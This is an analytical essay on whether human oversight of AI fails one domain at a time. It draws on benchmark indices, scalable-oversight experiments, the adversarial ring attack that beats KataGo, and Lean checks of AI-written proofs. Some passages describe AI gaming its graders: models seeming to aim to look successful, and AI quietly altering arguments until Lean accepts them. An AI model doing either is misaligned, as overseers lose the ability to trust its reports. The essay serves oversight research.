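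Mathematics and software look much closer together. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It also calculates separate versions of the index from the benchmarks in a single domain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's model 170 in mathematics, 164 in software and 166 overall.

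The scores compare GPT-6 Astra with other models, not with people. A mathematics score of 170 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall score of 170. The six-point gap between its mathematics and programming scores therefore does not show that it is closer to surpassing mathematicians than programmers. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method also scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace, so the scores cannot be used to tell which domain is improving faster in the long run.

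The scores do show that models' strengths differ by developer. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software, three points above both its overall score and GPT-6 Astra's software score. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds the same strength in most generations of Claude, though the weakness in mathematics may be narrowing. The order in which graders lose the ability to check models' work in each domain could therefore depend partly on whose model people use.

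### How far apart graders' limits are

Expertise in one field does not transfer well to another. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection of human scores on AI benchmarks includes results for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. People with or pursuing doctorates in the relevant field got 81% right. Similarly educated people from other fields got 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The test exaggerates the difference because its makers selected questions that outsiders tended to get wrong. Still, a biologist would be a poor judge of an unexplained answer in quantum chemistry.

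Tasks also differ in how much a given shortfall in the overseer's ability weakens oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measured this with weaker AI models overseeing stronger ones in four games. The gap was 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, where the weaker player would be expected to score about 9%. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a wargame. Because the overseers were AI models, these percentages are weak evidence of how people would do. But if people are at all similar, a specialist who is somewhat outclassed could remain useful in one task and be nearly useless in another.

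In the same study, a player's skill at each game rose with general ability only between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, players were too weak for extra ability to help, and on the upper one, they had little left to learn. If real domains have ceilings like this, the gap between AI systems and their graders may stop growing in some of them, and a few of the crossings may never happen.

The date depends on the distance between AI and its graders. Let $A_d$ be the level of AI work in domain *d* today, $H_d$ the most advanced work that graders there can judge, and *v* the number of points by which AI improves each year. If progress is steady and the graders do not improve, the number of years until the crossing date is

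$$t_d=\frac{H_d-A_d}{v}$$

Suppose AI is 20 points further along in mathematics than in biology. If people can also judge mathematics that is 20 points more advanced than the biology they can judge, AI passes their limit in both fields on the same day. So AI abilities and graders' limits can both vary widely between domains, and oversight can still fail in all of them at about the same time. Something like this may well happen. Wei argues that AI learns fastest where good checks exist, and the same checks help human graders. Where AI is strong and graders are weak, the two differences add up, and oversight fails sooner.

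### From gaps in level to gaps in time

Suppose, for illustration, that oversight fails in the last domain at a capability level 30 points higher than in the first. If capability grows by 15 points a year, the failures span two years. If it grows by 45 points a year, they span eight months. The capability gap is the same in both cases, so it does not by itself determine how far apart in time the failures occur.

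If oversight fails in the last domain eight months after it fails in the first, and a new oversight method takes a year to build and test, the failures are in effect simultaneous because the method won't be ready for any of them. If the method takes only a month, it will be ready well before the last domain fails.

| Growth in capability | Time from first to last failure | Remedy takes 1 month | Remedy takes 1 year | Remedy takes 3 years |
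|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points a year | 4 years | One at a time | One at a time | One at a time |
| 15 points a year | 2 years | One at a time | One at a time | Broad wave |
| 45 points a year | 8 months | One at a time | Broad wave | Broad wave |

The middle speed is close to the actual speed. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. The 30-point gap is harder to check, because the index has no scores for graders.

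The gap between computer use and software suggests how far apart their crossing dates could plausibly be. AI's time horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter in computer use, a difference of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the gap equals about 27 to 33 points, which would take around two years to cover at the index's current pace. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the doubling time in software as seven months, possibly falling to four in 2024. If computer use improves at the same rate, it would reach software's present level in just over three to nearly four years at the slower pace, or about two years at the faster one. These estimates concern what AI can do, so they would apply to crossing dates only if people could judge equally long tasks in both domains.

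Models improve much faster than that in some weak areas. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the example of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game. The best models had trouble winning it at first, but six months later they won more than nine runs in ten at the base difficulty. At its trend rate, the general index rises only about seven points in that time. For computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 test, against 65.7% for its predecessor, while taking about half as long per task. That is a clear improvement, but we can't tell from these results how much of the gap in time horizons remains.

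Progress could also slow, which would stretch the gaps. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power used for training and experiments. If the growth rate of computing power halved, a two-year gap between domains would become a four-year gap. The forecast leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up progress by improving their own software, which would shorten the gaps.

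### A forecast with four kinds of ability

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried to put dates on when AI passes people at different kinds of task. Its starting point was Epoch AI's index, in which a model with capability $C_m$, taking a benchmark with difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$, has a predicted score of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

The Lab entered groups of people into the calculation as if they were models. On the single capability scale this produced, average people ranked above experts. The experts had mostly taken difficult science tests, while average people had taken common-sense tests and visual puzzles, which are easy for people but were hard for AI. The Lab first avoided the problem by leaving out 8 of the 38 benchmarks. In September 2026 it replaced the single scale with four.

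In the new model, each person or AI system *m* has four abilities $\theta_{mk}$, and each benchmark *b* has four positive weights $a_{bk}$ for how much it draws on them. With $g_b$ as the score from guessing and $d_b$ as the difficulty, we can write the expected score as

$$g_b+\frac{1-g_b}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_k a_{bk}\theta_{mk}-d_b\right)}}$$

Because the abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

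The four scales are abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks (long pieces of work rather than single questions) and older question-answering tests. The Lab made no forecast for the older tests, because nobody had run the leading models on them. These are the central estimates for the other three:

| Kind of task | Leading models around the end of August 2026 | Forecast |
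|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic tasks | Level with skilled generalists | Above committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Level with skilled generalists, below experts | Level with domain experts by spring 2027, above top performers by mid-2028 |

Every model on the science scale since 2023 has been above the human groups, which puts science about four years ahead of puzzles at the expert level. But the Lab attributes this lead to the tests, which reward remembering facts from a whole field more than doing research. The dates when AI reaches the expert level on agentic tasks and on puzzles are months apart. If oversight failed in each domain on these dates and a remedy took a year, the remedy for the first failure would come too late to use in the second domain.

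The data behind these dates are thin. Only 6% of the possible pairings of a person or model with a benchmark have a score. Many sets of abilities fit so few scores equally well, so the Lab had to add assumptions. It required its estimates to rate experts at least as good as generalists at everything, and committees at least as good as their members. It also favoured estimates in which each new release in a family of models improved on the previous one.

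Even then, four of the ten runs of the calculation disagreed with the other six. Those four fit the scores equally well but place human groups lower on agentic tasks and higher on puzzles. In them, AI is about to pass every human group on agentic tasks but has not yet reached the average person on puzzles. The same data are therefore compatible with the two domains being months apart or much further apart. The table uses the six runs that agree, and their 95% ranges extend for several more years.

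More fundamentally, the Lab's scores for its human groups measure how well people answer questions, but oversight depends on how well they grade answers, which is often easier. The human scores for the agentic scale include none from the three benchmarks that define it most clearly. The figures for expert committees in law and finance, both 79.6%, instead record how often experts agreed with one another. That is closer to a measure of grading, but experts can agree and still be wrong.

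A test on real tasks suggests that people can sometimes still grade AI's work after AI outperforms them at answering questions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work to six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. AI had passed every human group on the science scale months earlier, yet Epoch AI could still tell that the models' work was not good enough.

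### If AI speeds up AI research

The argument that oversight fails one domain at a time is weakest if progress accelerates, because faster progress shortens every gap between failures. AI systems that take over AI research might also improve all their weak areas at once. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, when the trend implied about 168. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that AI contributions to research could accelerate progress, but that the score is only one data point. The score is also right at the upper edge of the range in which Epoch AI expected 90% of new record scores to fall, so Claude Fable 5.2 could be an unusually good model on the old trend.

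Unevenness may slow this process. AI research consists of many tasks, and extreme speed at some of them helps only to the extent that they can substitute for the others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, research moves only as fast as its slowest task. As σ rises, extra work of one kind better compensates for a shortage of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a central value of 0.61 and a range of 0 to 0.83.

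As an illustration, suppose research has two equally important kinds of task, and AI makes one of them unlimitedly fast while the other stays as it was. In the standard economic model with constant elasticity, for σ below 1, total research output rises by a factor of at most

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

At σ = 0.61, the speed-up is limited to about threefold. If the index rose in proportion to research output, growth would go from 15 points a year to 45, and two years of growth would take eight months. At σ = 0 there is no speed-up, and at σ = 0.83 the limit is nearly thirtyfold. Weak spots in AI research might therefore protect the gaps between domains or barely protect them, depending on the value of σ, which nobody knows well.

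Such protection would also be temporary, because the remaining tasks would stop slowing progress once AI mastered them. For example, four domains might have graders that fail at levels 15 points apart, with progress at 15 points a year between the first two failures and doubling after each later one. The gaps between failures would then be twelve months, six months and three months. Someone who had seen only the first two failures would expect the third in another year, but it would come in six months. Early failures can therefore be far apart even if most of the later ones come close together.

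### Failures that nobody notices

An early failure is a useful warning only if people recognise it. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that societies build an "immune system" by dealing with smaller versions of a danger, but they cannot do this with failures they mistake for success. Such mistakes are easy to make because accepted work can keep improving after grading has stopped helping.

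AI systems may also make failures harder to notice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current models have a fairly general tendency, across many domains, to try to look as if they have performed well, possibly at the expense of other goals. If that is right, bad work will tend to look good wherever graders are weak, and graders in the first domain to fail may see little reason to warn anyone. This tendency would also be a common cause of failure in very different fields, as would the limits that all human graders share.

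*Automated alignment is harder than you think* observes that in most fields, later research or the behaviour of real systems often exposes errors that people missed. It argues that AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is an exception because developers cannot safely wait for errors to surface. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. Asking other AI systems to check the assessment may not help much, since systems that share weights, training methods and data may make the same errors.

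The longer it takes to discover that oversight has failed in one domain, the less time is left for a remedy before it fails in the next. If the two failures come two years apart and a remedy takes a year, people have a year to discover the first. If they come eight months apart, even immediate discovery is too late to prevent the second. If the first domain's errors take five years to surface, the second failure happens before anyone notices the first in either case.

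## Go: superhuman play with gaps that people can see

KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, plays ordinary games far better than any person, and professionals use it to analyse their own games. It also had a weakness, now well documented, that nobody noticed for years. In 2022, researchers trained a second program that beat KataGo almost every time, even though beginners can beat that program.

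### Single moves and finished games

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. Whoever controls more of the board wins, after an adjustment for who went first, so anyone can check the result by counting.

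Single moves are much harder to grade, because their value depends on everything that follows. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a head start of two stones. He lost the first and said afterwards that KataGo's third move had completely surprised him and ruined his preparation, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Shin spends more than ten hours a day studying with Go programs, so few people are better placed to judge such a move. The report attributes his defeat to his own mistake at move 90, so the result didn't settle whether KataGo's third move was good.

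KataGo learned by playing against itself and training on the final scores, so it needed no human graders. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches through likely continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated that KataGo surpasses the best human players somewhere above 128 visits.

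### An opponent trained to find mistakes

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program built only to beat one version of KataGo. KataGo stayed frozen while the adversary learned, unlike in ordinary self-play, where both sides keep improving. When choosing a move, the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict the reply. The adversary began with random play, so the researchers first set it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

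The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while a few stray stones still denied it territory under the strict scoring rules KataGo had trained on. This worked in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo did little or no searching. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

They then repeated the training against the repaired program, and the new adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting well above human level. With ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and less than 2% as many games.

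The adversary is not good at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also had only a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server. So the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. A single rating for each player cannot describe this cycle, because ratings assume that a player who beats stronger opponents will also beat weaker ones.

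### A ring of stones

The adversary wins by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones. It first places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds that group with stones that eventually join up. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring, usually by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring.

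In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary set up the inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement around move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved its stones with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often changes its estimate only one move before the capture.

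The ring itself seems to cause the network's errors. In one position, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but altered the score by at most one point, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. More search helps, but not reliably. The researchers gave KataGo a billion search visits in each of five positions where it had its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move every time.

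Other programs share the weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those are low rates, but an earlier version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program on the server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

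### Three attempts at a repair

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

The first defence starts a small share of KataGo's practice games from hand-picked ring positions. After a year of this training, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained the adversary further against the new version, the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. They also found a new "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the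 new attacks to the training, but the researchers found another ring attack that beat the May 2024 version.

In the second defence, an arms race of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With a modest amount of search, KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games. The final KataGo still lost 90% of games to one new attack and 81% to another, which took 5% as much computing power to train as KataGo. Both attacks won less often when KataGo searched more, and the second won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

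The third defence replaced the convolutional network used by KataGo and the other vulnerable programs whose designs are public. Convolutional networks build up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, so they might not detect that a long chain of stones closes into a loop. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two out of three games against professionals, but a retrained adversary beat it 78% of the time.

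| Program attacked | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Adversary's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring positions added | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions added | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits |
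| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The defences made attacks harder, but a developer who tested the new KataGo only against known attacks would have wrongly concluded that the problem was nearly solved. People see the later rings as minor variations, and someone who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately.

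Nobody has established why Go programs fall for these attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays itself may never explore positions that both sides misjudge. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, had suspected convolutional networks but conceded that the transformer result counts against that. The commenter now suggests that the attacks delay the disaster beyond what the program can foresee. Wang and colleagues have some evidence for this. When KataGo searched more deeply, the traps that beat it closed about eight moves after its last chance to escape, instead of six.

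A complete repair may still be possible. Training KataGo against a known attack takes little computing power, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much in the arms race, so faster ways of finding them would help. Tseng and colleagues also cite another team's hybrid of the two network designs, which handled a set of ring positions better but not perfectly. The newest version of KataGo they tested themselves dates from May 2024, so their results do not show whether the program that Shin played still has the flaw. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a former opponent of the program AlphaGo, said in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which reports the remark, gives no test results, but his description closely resembles the ring attack.

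By May 2024, Wu's repair had been under way for 17 months and was still incomplete, even though grading takes no effort in Go. Even a one-year repair would make failures eight months apart effectively simultaneous, because the second would occur before the first was fixed.

### Why nobody noticed

KataGo's users had about three years to find the ring, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them exploited it. Ordinary games gave them little chance to find it, while the adversary creates it on purpose in game after game. If, for illustration, a misjudged ring decided one ordinary game in 10,000, it would lower KataGo's average win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, and someone who reviewed 1,000 games would have a 90% chance of never seeing one.

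A reviewer who noticed a ring might also have trusted KataGo over their own judgment. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report on Shin's second game, observes that when the program ignores a group in danger, its opponents are almost certain that it has an answer ready. They are usually right, and a supervisor who overruled every strange-looking move would make KataGo much weaker. But a supervisor who trusted KataGo in the same way would also excuse the one kind of neglect that loses the game.

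This limits what we can conclude from novices being able to see the flaw. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if its worst play is better than ordinary human play. To test this, they imagine an all-knowing observer who may hand any decision to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if there are moments when that person would consistently and deliberately do much better. Every program they tested fails, because an amateur can stop these attacks virtually every time. But the imaginary observer chooses when the person takes over, which is the hardest part of the job. Real supervisors have to find those moments themselves, and in Go they needed a directed search to do so.

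For scalable oversight, that search is also the most encouraging result, because it suggests that an overseer can find a system's mistakes without matching its general ability. The adversary played like a beginner, yet it exposed a serious flaw in a program far stronger than any human. However, the search depended on a frozen copy of KataGo that the researchers could query freely, around a million games, and an automatic score for each game.

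### How special Go is

In training, the rules of Go graded every finished game correctly, so grader informativeness was 1. KataGo developed the flaw anyway, because even a perfect grader can only grade situations that come up. Since the failure came from poor coverage rather than poor grading, it is weak evidence about fuzzy tasks, where people may be unable to recognise bad work even when they examine it. Such tasks could easily have both problems. An adversary could produce thousands of strange essays or business plans, but without a reliable score it couldn't tell which ones had exposed a mistake.

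Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than almost anywhere else, because the programs are far better than people, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and self-play already trains the programs against an opponent trying to win. If defences fail in Go, the researchers expect more open-ended uses of AI to be even harder to defend.

This argument is weaker if self-play causes the flaw. Language models first learn from human-written text, including many human mistakes, and do not spend most of their training playing a copy of themselves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. But language models and image classifiers also fail on inputs designed to fool them, so self-play cannot be the only source of such failures. The Go results make it reasonable to expect hidden gaps in other very capable systems, but they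 don't show how common those gaps are or whether they will be as hard to fix.

The gaps also matter less where nobody is looking for them. A player who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games may never encounter a ring, so KataGo's average performance is the right measure for that player. A system that strangers can attack, or whose rare mistakes are catastrophic, should also be tested on its worst performance.

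### Whether to call the programs superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a program should not be called superhuman if strong human players can beat it. It also raises the question of whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could remove, or so many flaws that someone can always find another. Later experiments suggest the answer is somewhere in between. Attacks could still be found after nine rounds of training, but most of the reliable ones still used rings of stones.

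Wang and colleagues still call KataGo superhuman, and results from ordinary play support them. Shin, the world's best player, needed a two-stone head start to beat it. He won his second and third games and took the match, but he began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead with an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won by avoiding fights and protecting his lead. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had done so years earlier using the ring. A player weaker than Shin who knew about the ring could give a KataGo program nine stones and still win.

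## Mathematics: proofs that computers check

KataGo's flaw went unnoticed despite perfect scoring because the positions that exposed it hardly ever arose in play. A mathematical proof covers every case, including those nobody would think to try. If a computer can check the proof, graders no longer need to be as skilled as whoever wrote it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and nobody can yet explain it from beginning to end, but volunteers established within a day that it was correct.

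### How Lean works

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

In Lean, a statement is a type, or kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, called a proof term. Take the claim that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. This is a proof term for it:

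`fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

Here `h` stands for any proof of "P and Q". Such a proof is a pair in which `h.1` proves P and `h.2` proves Q, so `⟨h.2, h.1⟩` proves "Q and P". A small program called the kernel works out the type of each piece and compares the type of the whole with the statement. It would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, which has a proof of P where the statement requires a proof of Q.

People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They give short commands to programs called tactics, which build the term for them, or leave the job to an AI model. Unreliable tactics or models do no harm, because the kernel checks the finished term regardless of its source.

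Proofs can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Until recently, few people translated their work into Lean because it took so long. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines generated by its AI in 11 days.

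### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis implies the tightest possible limit on the gap between the actual count of primes below any given number and the count mathematicians expect. Researchers had already built thousands of results on the assumption that it was true.

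By August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to solve the problem, although Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it improved a lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. Alpöge dates the work on the successful proof from 6 October to 16 November. He released it on 20 November as Lean code with a four-page note. Maier reports that the code came in 175,187 files, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Claude and Alpöge had also drafted a prose version, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and he chose not to publish it. At 20 pages a day, one person would need 34 years to read it. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

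*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives an outline. A zero to the right of the line would force certain sums over the primes to swing widely. The proof shows that, throughout long stretches of *x*, combinations of these sums stay below

$$x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$$

for any small positive ε, which rules out such a zero. The zeta function also has a symmetry that would pair a stray zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either. Mathematicians understand these last steps well. The difficulty is in the bound itself, which depends on a chain of about √*x* theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using a chain that long.

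### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities dated 21 November, goes through each question and expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

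Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal statement was already part of Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it over a year before the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit Claude. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number *s*,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

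A number theorist can check this line in a minute or two, though it relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which experts have also vetted.

The next check is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Compiling can require a large machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could make no claims about the code until the company lent him a 96-core machine. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, including Andrew Sutherland of MIT, whose log records no errors in any of the 175,187 files (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

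The third question is whether the code proves the right statement. An AI model could redefine the zeta function somewhere in 17 million lines, so that the last line looked right but meant something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in that file exactly. Sutherland also found that the Mathlib files behind the proof matched the official ones byte for byte.

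Finally, Buzzard asks whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. The volunteers exported the proof as about 62 gigabytes of raw data and ran it through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. One of them, nanoda, accepted the proof after 28 minutes on a large machine, and another, con-leche, accepted it in just over three minutes.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that another mathematician had been reading Masullo's draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems. Masullo's proof was far shorter than Alpöge's and written in ordinary mathematical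 prose, but it was much harder to check.

### Proving the wrong statement

The official Lean manual warns that the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one someone intended. Lean's kernel has an informativeness close to 1 as a grader of proofs but about zero as a grader of statements, because it accepts a proof of the wrong theorem as readily as a proof of the right one.

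Division by zero is a simple example. Ordinary mathematics leaves 1/0 undefined, but functions in Lean have to return a value for every input, so by convention *x*/0 is 0. Suppose that someone wants to know whether 1/*x* = 0 has a real solution, and writes:

`∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0`

This reads "there is a real number *x* such that 1/*x* = 0". No such number exists in ordinary mathematics, but Lean accepts a one-step proof that takes *x* = 0. The kernel has made no mistake, because the statement is true under Lean's version of division, where 1/0 = 0. The author has to add the condition that *x* is not zero, which makes the statement false. The condition *s* ≠ 1 in Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis serves a similar purpose, because the zeta function has no ordinary value at 1 but Lean has to give it one.

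Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately used a similar trick on the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a condition that used this subtraction, which let the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 gave the right sum only for 6.

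Anyone who tried the number 20 would have spotted the error, so testing a statement on a few cases is a good precaution, though it would not catch everything. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, gives a theorem that appears to show that primes are odd but assumes that the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem applies to no number. Accidental errors also get into widely used benchmarks. The benchmark miniF2F, which tests AI systems on competition mathematics in formal languages, included a misstated problem from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad.

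The risk grows with the length of the statement. On Xena, Buzzard gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, whose formal statement needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet have. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of all the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable up to a point. The proof would fail if a definition accidentally left a group off the list, because the theorem would be false. But a definition that accidentally let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof would not reveal the mistake.

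People can also wrongly assume that a paper's Lean code proves its main theorem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those cases, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proved only a corollary.

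*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, does not match the written proof. An AI system told to produce code that Lean accepts can change the argument without saying so until Lean accepts it. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder in general than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

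This is a serious objection to using Lean to certify a written proof, but a weaker one to using it to certify a theorem. If the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts a proof of it, the theorem is true even if the accompanying paper is nonsense. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) found that some intermediate results in Anthropic's proof differ from those in the papers it draws on, but none of the differences he investigated established an error, and the final theorem was the right one. The result about ambiguity also concerns arbitrary texts, so it does not prevent number theorists from agreeing on what one line about the zeta function means.

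### Axioms and bugs

A proof also depends on its axioms, the statements it takes for granted. Lean has three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same. Authors can add more, and a careless or dishonest author could add the desired theorem itself. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) said that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so it is easy to check whether an author has added any. The Riemann proof uses only the standard three.

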